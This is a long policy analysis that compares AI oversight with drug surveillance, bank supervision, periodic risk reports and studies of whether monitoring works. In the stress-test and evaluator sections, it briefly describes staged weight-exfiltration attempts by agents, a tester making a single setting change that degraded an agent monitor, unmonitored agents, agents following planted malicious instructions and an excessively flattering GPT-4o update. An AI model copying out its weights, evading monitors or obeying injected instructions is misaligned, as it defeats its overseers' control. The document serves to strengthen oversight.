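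Linked records gave a third kind of evidence. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues used the files of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian insurer that also runs hospitals, so its files recorded both what members took and what happened to them. Among 1.4 million members who had used painkillers of this broad type, they found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. They matched these people with 31,496 similar members who had not fallen ill, and compared which drugs the two groups had been taking at the time. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with Vioxx than with celecoxib, a rival drug. At high doses they were about 3.6 times as high, though the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 10.

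Each design made up for a weakness in the others. The trials assigned patients to Vioxx at random, so differences between the patients were unlikely to explain the results. The Kaiser study had no random assignment, and its records contained little about smoking or aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a sample of members to ask. But it covered ordinary patients at the doses their doctors had chosen, which let Graham estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

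Depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts are common, as heart attacks are, and many people have them without ever using a chatbot. A report that a user became depressed can be a reason to investigate whether the chatbot contributed, but even ten thousand such reports couldn't show whether it did.

### How Sentinel sends a question to the data

In 2007, after the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people. The FDA began a pilot in 2009 and launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016. Sentinel has no central store of patients' records. Insurers and hospital systems keep their own data and take part in four steps:

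1. Each organisation copies its records into a common format, so that the date of a prescription, for example, is in the same column everywhere.
2. A coordinating centre writes one program for the FDA's question, such as how many new users of a drug went to hospital with bleeding.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and checks the output.
4. The organisations return counts or summary statistics, and the centre pools them.

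An early test of the pilot was dabigatran, a blood thinner the FDA approved in 2010. The agency then received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking it. Warfarin, the drug it was replacing, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had less reason to report it. The pilot added counts of use, which the reports lacked. In the pilot's data, there were 1.6 hospital stays for bleeding in the stomach or gut per 100,000 days of dabigatran use, against 3.5 for warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4.

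Those figures did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2015 the FDA and its partners published a study of 134,414 older Medicare patients that matched the groups on age, illnesses and other drugs. Bleeding inside the skull was again much rarer with dabigatran (by 66%), but serious gut bleeding was 28% more common. Counting use had corrected the false alarm from the case reports but introduced a smaller error, which the matched study removed.

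Sentinel also misses things because patients change insurers, pay cash for medicines or buy them over the counter, and because doctors enter diagnoses partly to get paid. Its design could still suit AI hosts, which have good reasons to keep conversations on their own servers. They would first have to agree on a common format and on what counts as a conversation.

### What AI companies publish about use

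OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduced the company's first large usage study in September 2025. People were then sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI now publishes data regularly under the name Signals. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) added figures by country and reported more than a billion users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), released in October, covers 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries.

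Signals is of limited use as a denominator for calculating rates of harm. It leaves out accounts that organisations manage, and apart from ranking countries by messages per person, OpenAI publishes mostly shares, such as the 7.8% of messages that concern images and other media. A health ministry that had counted 40 harmful conversations would therefore have no national total to divide them by.

The samples are also small for studying rare harms. According to a data guide from early 2026, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month worldwide and adds random noise to protect privacy. A problem that affected 0.05% of messages would appear about 50 times in each month's sample, but only about once every two months among messages from a country that sent 1% of the total.

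Anthropic's June Economic Index, the latest edition, samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions relied on single weeks. It also links use to survey answers. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions each from about 9,700 respondents and found that those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic can't rule out that optimistic people delegate more to begin with. The sample was also unusual, since only 12% of respondents were women, about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. Still, the survey shows that a developer can connect records of use with something outside the chats.

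Outside researchers have begun to use such data to answer their own questions. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in them.

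The pilot resembles a single site of Sentinel, with a less reliable way of coding the data. A poorly worded question can put conversations into the wrong category, and nobody can read them to check. Some questions that had worked in the researchers' tests on WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The pilot also missed business customers, because Anthropic excluded its Team, Enterprise and API data. An audit by Imperial College London identified no users, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) disputes that the audit ruled out attacks by someone who plants conversations in the data.

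The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the use of agents without any company's logs. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that agents can use to do things such as search a database, send an email or move cryptocurrency. Developers publish these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein could also count downloads for about a quarter of the tools. Tools that change something, instead of only reading or analysing it, grew from 27% of use, as measured by downloads, in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein also found that the number of servers offering tools that can make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026.

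A regulator could use these trends to decide where to look next, and AISI worked on the project with the Bank of England. But download counts are a poor denominator for a rate of harm, because Stein could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. One company may download a payment tool once and run it a million times, while another downloads it every night for automatic tests and never makes a payment. The counts also omit agents that use privately built tools.

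### OpenAI's rates of conversations in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an early example of a rate that takes use into account. In October 2025 the company estimated how many of its users showed signs of a mental health crisis:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
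| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. By December, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). At that size, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people will show the same signs for months.

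A classifier identified these conversations, and because they are so rare, even a low error rate can greatly change the estimate. If it detected 80% of people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and never raised a false alarm, a measured share of 0.15% would mean a true share of about 0.19%, or 1.5 million people. If it detected the same 80% but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. It did not publish the classifier's error rates with the estimates or explain whether it had corrected for them.

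Even a perfect classifier could not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. About 5% of American adults report in a government survey each year that they have seriously considered suicide, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users whatever its effect on them. The survey can't serve as a comparison because it covers thoughts over a year, while OpenAI looked for signs in a week's conversations.

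A more useful measure of the product would be how often ChatGPT answered these people badly. OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%, but not how common they had been. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages. If 1% of the answers had been unsatisfactory, a 65% reduction would leave about 4,400 a day, and if 10% had been, it would leave about 44,000. On a set of test conversations, OpenAI's newer model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%, but OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the scores don't show the failure rate in ordinary use.

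### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Researchers can test whether chatbots affect people by assigning their use at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by MIT and OpenAI that did this with 981 adults. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups.

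After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People who had personal conversations ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose what to talk about. These differences were small, with coefficients for loneliness, scored from 1 to 4, between 0.03 and 0.04.

In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this result is no better protected against confounding than the Kaiser records. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, though that doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. The trial also had few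 heavy users. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the highest was under 28.

The trial also could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it, because every group used it. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

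Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to a waiting list or to four weeks of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Without the waiting-list group for comparison, the whole 6.1-point drop would have been attributed to Therabot. The result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, since clinicians helped to design Therabot and staff monitored its messages.

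De Freitas and colleagues also found, in a set of experiments, that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. In one experiment, the relief recurred each day for a week. That doesn't rule out harm over a year, and none of these trials lasted long enough to test for it.

### What it would take to link AI use to outcomes

Trials of this size can't detect an effect on rare events. Suppose 5 in 10,000 people go to hospital for self-harm in a year, and that heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 6. Researchers would need to follow about 860,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No one is likely to run such a trial, so the evidence would have to come from linked records.

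Kaiser could link Vioxx to heart disease because it recorded prescriptions and diagnoses under the same membership number. An AI company has records of what users typed, and a hospital has records of who arrived with an overdose, but the two sets of records share no identifier. Linking use to harm would require one, along with dates of use, the model version and some measure of each person's health before they started using AI. It would also require a comparison group. People who don't use chatbots would be a misleading one, since they probably differ from users in age, work and many other ways. Comparing heavy with light users, or the same person in different months, would be somewhat fairer.

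The simplest lawful way to link use to harm is to recruit volunteers who consent to share their chat histories and have them linked to their medical records. EU law gives health data special protection, but explicit consent is one of the grounds for using it. Volunteers differ from other people, however, and people in crisis may be the least likely to sign up. Stein and colleagues add that knowing about the sharing biases the sample.

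A national statistics office could cover far more people. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Digital Economy Act of 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics (ONS) require businesses to supply data, and the ONS already links death records to the census. In principle, an AI company could send the ONS scrambled account details and weekly hours of use, but no conversations. The ONS would match these to its own records and release only tables. Lawyers would have to settle whether the existing powers cover this, and Parliament might reasonably want to vote on it first.

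In the United States, health privacy law lets hospitals and insurers give records to public health agencies, which helps make Sentinel possible. It does not require AI companies to supply records of AI use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could ask for those records, but would depend on the companies' cooperation unless Congress required them to provide the data.

Developers that release a new version gradually could test whether it harms users. They could choose at random who gets it first and survey both groups a few weeks later, with users' consent and an outside ethics review. If a million users received an update a month early and reported more distress than those still waiting, the update would be the likely cause. Such a test would not show whether chatbots are good or bad for people overall, but it could give early warning of a change like the one that made GPT-4o excessively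 flattering.

All of these methods depend on a host that keeps records. To study people who run an open-weight model on their own laptops, researchers would have to ask them instead.

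## Periodic returns, inspections and stress tests: financial supervision

Researchers may need years to link AI use to harm, but bank supervisors need answers sooner because a bank can fail in two days. They collect the same figures from every bank each quarter, send examiners to look for what the figures leave out, and estimate how large banks would cope with a hypothetical crisis. AI developers now write regular reports too, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive cited bank supervision when he promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company.

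### How a supervisor watches a bank between crises

American banks file a public return, the call report, within about a month of the end of each quarter. It has fixed lines for items such as deposits, income and loans more than 90 days overdue, with instructions on what belongs in each. If overdue loans rise from 1% to 3% of all loans at one bank while similar banks stay at 1%, the supervisor knows where to send examiners to find out why.

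Examiners work all year at the largest banks and visit most others every 12 to 18 months. They can read board papers, loan files and internal audits, and question staff. In a loan file, they might find that the bank keeps lending a property developer the money for his repayments, so that his loan never counts as overdue. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides on recent research, reports that examiners add information missing from public data, and add more when they work on site.

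Under the CAMELS system, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The bank learns its ratings but may not publish them, because news of a bad one could start a bank run. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the examiners were too lenient.

When examiners find a fault, they usually begin by telling the bank in writing what to correct. If the bank delays, the supervisor can move to a confidential agreement, then to a public order, fines or the removal of managers. In extreme cases the authorities close the bank.

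### A stress test in numbers

A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its shareholders if it sold its assets and paid its debts. It protects depositors by absorbing losses first. Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond may count at zero, a home loan at part of its value and a typical business loan at full value.

Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, both in billions of dollars. Its capital ratio is 12/100, or 12%. The supervisor then imagines a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. Analysts estimate that the bank would lose 4 on business loans and 3 on home loans but earn 2 from its ordinary business, a net loss of 5:

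(12 − 5)/100 = 7%

If a stress test lowers a bank's capital ratio by 5 points, from 12% to 7%, the bank passes because the minimum is 4.5%. It would still pass with any fall up to 7.5 points. The Federal Reserve also uses the result to set requirements for large banks in normal times. Leaving dividends aside, this bank would need a ratio of 9.5%, which is the minimum plus the 5 points lost in the test, and its 12% meets that requirement.

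The calculation works because losses from defaulted mortgages and bad trades can both be measured in dollars and subtracted from capital. The bank also knows what it has lent and to whom, and past recessions give analysts some idea of how many borrowers will default. The supervisor gives every bank the same scenario, so a bank can't choose a mild recession for itself.

AI harms have no common unit of loss, so nobody can say how many defamatory articles equal one stolen password. Developers also have no reserve, like a bank's capital, that absorbs harm to other people. They often don't know what customers use their models for, which makes their exposures unclear. The common scenario is the easiest part of a stress test to borrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went through the same assessment of the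 risks from AI agents inside their companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

Evaluators could also stress-test a single safeguard. Suppose they hide 200 staged attempts to copy model weights to an outside server among agents' ordinary work. If one company's monitoring stops 190 and another's stops 150, 5% of attempts succeed at the first and 25% at the second. In a less standardised test, one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic and made it much less likely to monitor them. Anthropic fixed another fault, which had left some agents unmonitored, within a day of hearing about it.

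The 5% in this example would not be a forecast. Analysts can check loan-loss estimates against earlier recessions, but a real agent might try something unlike any of the 200 staged attempts.

### Silicon Valley Bank: faults found, repairs delayed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its total equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules left these losses out of its capital ratio unless it sold the bonds.

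On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, ranks the collapse as the third-largest bank failure in US history by nominal assets. Two other banks that failed that spring rank second and fourth.

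The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) concluded that Fed supervisors had missed how serious some of the bank's problems were and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. In late 2021 they issued six findings about how SVB planned for a shortage of cash, yet they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its rating for management and began drafting a confidential agreement to force improvements, but the bank failed before they finished it. By then SVB had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

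The bank's own risk figures were also unreliable. In April 2022 its managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which made it look less exposed to rising interest rates even though it held the same bonds. An examiner who saw only the model's output might have thought the risk had fallen.

A stress test would not have helped either. Under the rules for fast-growing banks, SVB was not due for its first supervisory test until 2024, and the 2022 scenario assumed that interest rates would fall.

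Switzerland had a similar experience with Credit Suisse that month. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Swiss supervisor had raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The supervisor later said that it also needed better powers.

With 31 findings open, supervisors may have known enough and needed to act sooner, or they may have written so many findings that the few about the bank's survival got too little attention. American policy has since moved towards the second view. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks. The FDIC's chairman says the change will focus oversight without weakening it, according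 to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap such limits, partly because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Regulators have also proposed changing the CAMELS ratings, according to Campbell (2026) in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*.

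SVB's weak governance and its interest-rate losses were connected, so it is risky to tell examiners to look only at financial results. But a manager can't tell from a bare list of 31 faults which to fix first. Each of an AI evaluator's findings would need a severity rating, a deadline, and a more senior person to inform if the deadline is missed.

### Periodic reports on medicines

Drug companies also report on a schedule, but they submit an argument supported by figures rather than a form full of numbers. In the EU, a company normally submits a periodic safety update report every six months for the first two years a medicine is on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators can change the schedule, and they often set one date for all medicines with the same active ingredient to assess them together.

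In the report, the company estimates how many people took the medicine, both in the latest period and since launch. It lists the signals it opened, investigated and closed, summarises new studies, and reviews the evidence of benefit. It then has to say whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Regulators may leave the product information unchanged, revise it, or suspend or withdraw the medicine.

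This format suits a product whose risks can't be reduced to a single number. A cancer drug that causes severe nausea may be worth taking, while a cold remedy with the same effect probably isn't. The company also has to revisit its earlier conclusions in the report. If it closed a safety signal about liver injury a year ago and has received ten new cases since, it must explain whether they change its conclusion.

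### The recurring reports AI developers write

The EU's Code of Practice is the nearest AI equivalent of the drug reporting schedule. A developer that has signed it sends the AI Office a model report when it releases a model with systemic risk. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The report explains how the developer assessed the risks, why it considers them acceptable and which safeguards it uses. The public may get only a summary, and the Code doesn't set a standard measure of how much a model is used, comparable to the estimate of patient numbers in a drug report.

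California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including before release. The summaries are confidential and have no fixed format. If one developer sent two pages on whether agents might escape and another sent twenty on cyberattacks, the office would struggle to tell which company was safer.

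Anthropic also publishes risk reports, including one in February 2026 and a redacted one in August. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on the risks from models that automate research. METR then published a second review to cover expected changes to the report, and listed the differences between the two reviews in an appendix. Readers could follow how the company's argument changed under criticism, which they can't do with bank examiners' findings because those are confidential.

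Illinois will require an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply with its law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law require regular risk reports and independent evaluators too.

Government institutes run their own tests, and their results are often easier to compare than companies' reports because the institutes can give several models the same tasks. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. But the institutes choose what to test and when, and they usually need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. They can download an open-weight model themselves once it is released.

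| Report | Who sees it | How often | Can readers compare firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank call report | Supervisors and the public | Quarterly | Yes, line by line |
| EU periodic drug report | Regulators | Every six months at first, then less often | Partly, for medicines with the same ingredient |
| Model report under the EU Code | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | At release, then normally every six months for the most capable models | Hardly, without standard figures |
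| SB 53 summary | California's emergency office | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | No, because it is confidential and has no fixed format |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The public, with redactions; evaluators see more | February and August in 2026 | No, because the company chooses the contents |
| Government tests | The institute and developer; sometimes the public | Irregularly | Yes, when models take the same test |
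| METR's four-company pilot | The public, with redactions | Once so far | Partly |

Adding a few numbers to the AI reports would not make them comparable unless the numbers had shared definitions. Suppose one developer says it monitors 98% of its agents' sessions and another says 90%. If the first leaves out short tests and the second includes them, the second may be watching more closely. The call report's instructions settle questions like this for banks.

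### What financial authorities collect about AI

Financial supervisors have begun to monitor AI because banks depend on it. In its October 2025 report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together authorities from major economies, found that most authorities were at an early stage in this work. They relied on surveys and conversations with firms, and lacked the shared definitions needed to compare results across countries. The FSB suggested indicators of how widely firms use AI and how much they depend on a few suppliers, including whether a service supports a critical function and how easily the firm could replace it.

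A list of suppliers can hide that dependence. Suppose five banks buy fraud-detection software from five vendors, and four of the vendors use the same AI model. The banks' returns would list five companies, but one outage could disable the software at four banks. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most-used cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most-used model providers made up 44% of the model providers.

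Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that American examiners now ask about AI in every routine bank examination. So far they are mainly gathering facts and have not required particular practices. According to The Daily Record (2026), their questions include how a bank checks its vendors' subcontractors, what it would do after a safety breach at a vendor, and who has the authority to switch a system off.

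Banks can't always answer an examiner's questions about an AI model. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, compare AI with the scorecards that banks relied on to decide who got a loan. A scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, so an examiner could read it and ask why each factor was there. A bank that rents an AI model may have nothing similar to show, and the model can change without the bank's involvement.

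Supervisors may therefore need information from the technology companies themselves. The EU's DORA lets European authorities directly oversee technology providers they consider critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Companies can also share information voluntarily. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic agreed in May to brief the FSB on weaknesses its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in the financial system's defences. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had asked for the briefing, which the FSB had no power to require.

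Financial supervisors keep much of what they learn confidential. Gupta and colleagues point out that firms report AI trading failures confidentially, partly because publicity could unsettle markets or reveal a trading strategy. They propose a database that regulators would fill in, with percentages instead of amounts and no dates, so that readers could study patterns without identifying a firm. But without dates, researchers could not check whether failures were becoming more common.

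### Should AI companies have resident supervisors?

Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. One of his proposals was to give independent evaluators permanent access comparable to that of a company's own risk-assessment staff. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted this proposal at once and promised that the evaluators could publish without its editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive also committed to giving evaluators employee-like access. By 15 October, a METR team had begun working with such access at Anthropic, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

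Resident evaluators can see what a periodic report leaves out. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer's internal systems change too often for anyone to copy them reliably for outside testing, and that evaluators on site can question staff as soon as something looks odd. Resident evaluators would also know the systems before an incident. METR's team arrived at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and had to ask for missing transcripts. A resident evaluator might have seen the June alert when it appeared and asked why the test was still running.

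Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, sees a fundamental difference between Anthropic's evaluators and bank supervisors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story, cites her explanation that resident bank examiners can make a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers. Anthropic's evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

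Charnock and colleagues would give the evaluators more influence but no veto. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would answer each recommendation. They would take serious concerns first to a named senior employee, then to the board if the concerns remained unresolved and, as the system matured, to a government body. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want a supervisor who can block three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

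Even supervisors with strong powers risk capture by the firms they oversee. An examiner who spends years in one bank may come to share its view of risk, or hope for a job there. American law bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank they supervised for a year after leaving the regulator, and AI evaluators could accept a similar restriction. Conflicts of interest over funding are harder to address. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund it. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers.

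Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year, which five developers could match by paying $40 million each. With a common fund, a company that disliked an evaluator's report couldn't cancel the evaluator's contract. The independent body would still need members who did not owe their positions to the developers.

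Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation groups to move staff from other tasks, such as testing models before release, at least until the field grows. Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Because of a similar concern, the European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. An AI evaluator would need broader access to test whether a monitor works, but could use the developer's computers and leave the data there.

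Hill also warns that constant supervision is expensive and may favour large companies. Bank regulators deal with this by applying tougher rules only above a certain size, and the Federal Reserve plans to raise its thresholds, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). The weakness of this approach is that a bank can grow faster than the tougher rules take effect, as SVB did. An AI developer could grow faster still, so a threshold should probably depend on what its models can do as well as on its revenue, and trigger the tougher rules as soon as the developer crosses it.

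Companies can avoid scrutiny by opting out of voluntary evaluation, just as they can with voluntary incident reporting. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision also began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But expulsion was a serious penalty because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other. AI developers have no shared service of that kind, so a company that refused to admit evaluators could go on training models.

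## Does monitoring reduce harm? The studies that tested it

The main argument for paying for evaluators, reporting systems and flight data programmes is that they prevent harm. Counts of reports or findings can't show whether this is true, so researchers have looked for places where monitoring differed but little else did. Some of their best evidence comes from studies of workplace inspections and data breaches, outside the four industries.

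### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments rarely introduce monitoring by itself. The 2007 law that required the FDA to search health records also let the agency order companies to run new studies and change labels. If drug harms fell afterwards, it would be hard to say which power was responsible.

Better monitoring also uncovers more harm. As with Hospitals A and B, more reports may only mean that staff report a larger share of what goes wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure harm using a source that doesn't depend on the reports, such as death certificates or insurance claims.

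Politicians also tend to act after unusually bad years. If a country averages four serious crashes a year and has eight one year by bad luck, the next year will probably have fewer whether or not anyone passes a law. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the law appear responsible for the whole improvement.

Ideally, researchers would compare a monitored industry with a similar unmonitored one, but every country with large airlines investigates crashes, and every rich country supervises its banks. Researchers therefore have to rely on differences in when monitoring started or how intensive it was. The table ranks the main study designs from strongest to weakest.

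| Design | What researchers compare | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Firms chosen for monitoring by lottery, and firms not chosen | The result may not hold for other firms or other kinds of monitoring |
| Natural experiment | Places or firms that a rule reached at different times or to different degrees | The groups may differ in other ways, and the rule may affect both |
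| Time series | One place before and after a change, allowing for the earlier trend | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Before and after | Two totals | Existing trends and luck |
| Process study | Reports received and actions taken | Harm may not have changed at all |

### Inspections chosen by lottery

California's workplace safety agency has chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 workplaces the agency inspected with 409 similar ones it could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so the result did not depend on what the inspectors noticed.

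The inspectors could also fine employers and order repairs, so the experiment tested monitoring backed by enforcement. An observer without those powers might have achieved less.

### What happened when states required notice of data breaches

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without permission. The states acted at different times and chose different provisions, which created a natural experiment. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used it to estimate how each provision affected the number of identity thefts that people reported to the authorities. This is evidence about cybersecurity, and identity theft is easier to count than most harms from AI.

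Colorado and New Mexico illustrate the basic method. Colorado adopted a law in 2006, when New Mexico had none. Over the next year, reports in Colorado fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people, while those in New Mexico rose from 83 to 87.5. If reports in Colorado had also risen by 4.5, they would have reached 97. The law's estimated effect is therefore 8 fewer reports per 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. Kesari's main method, synthetic control, relies less on the choice of one neighbour. It builds an artificial Colorado by weighting states without the provision so that their average matches the real Colorado in the years before the law. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Kesari applied a version of this method to all the states with enough data and averaged the gaps.

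| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Any law requiring notice to consumers | −5.6% |
| Notice to the state attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
| No exception for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

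The difference between notifying consumers and notifying regulators makes sense if notice only helps when the recipient can act on it. An attorney general can investigate, but in surveys Kesari cites, only 9% to 30% of consumers signed up for identity-theft protection when a company offered it. The encryption rule may work differently. Most states excuse companies from giving notice if the stolen data were encrypted, but some had left it unclear whether this applied when the thief also had the key. Closing that loophole gave companies a reason to protect their keys.

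The last row is surprising because it suggests that requiring notice of every breach increased identity theft. Kesari's explanation is that companies must usually investigate a breach before they can claim the low-risk exception, and preparing for such investigations may improve their security. The extra notices may instead have led more people to report identity theft, though Kesari finds little support for this. The estimate also comes from only a handful of states, so it is weak evidence against broad reporting duties, but it suggests offering companies an exemption they can earn by investigating properly.

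The result for attorneys general is less certain than the single figure suggests. Arizona's estimated fall was more than 100 reports per 100,000 people, about ten times the average. When Kesari removed the states that their artificial versions matched poorly, the estimated effect shrank from 10.1%, slightly higher than the main estimate, to about 6%. Kesari also assigned the provision to random states at random dates 500 times. The real estimate lay near the edge of the resulting range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

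The effects of the individual provisions are harder to separate. According to Kesari's timeline, Florida introduced notice to regulators, notice to credit agencies and a time limit on the same day in July 2014, so the estimate for each may include some of the effect of the other two provisions. Spillovers, by contrast, could make the law look less effective than it was, because if a national company improves its security in response to Florida's law, people in states without such a law benefit too.

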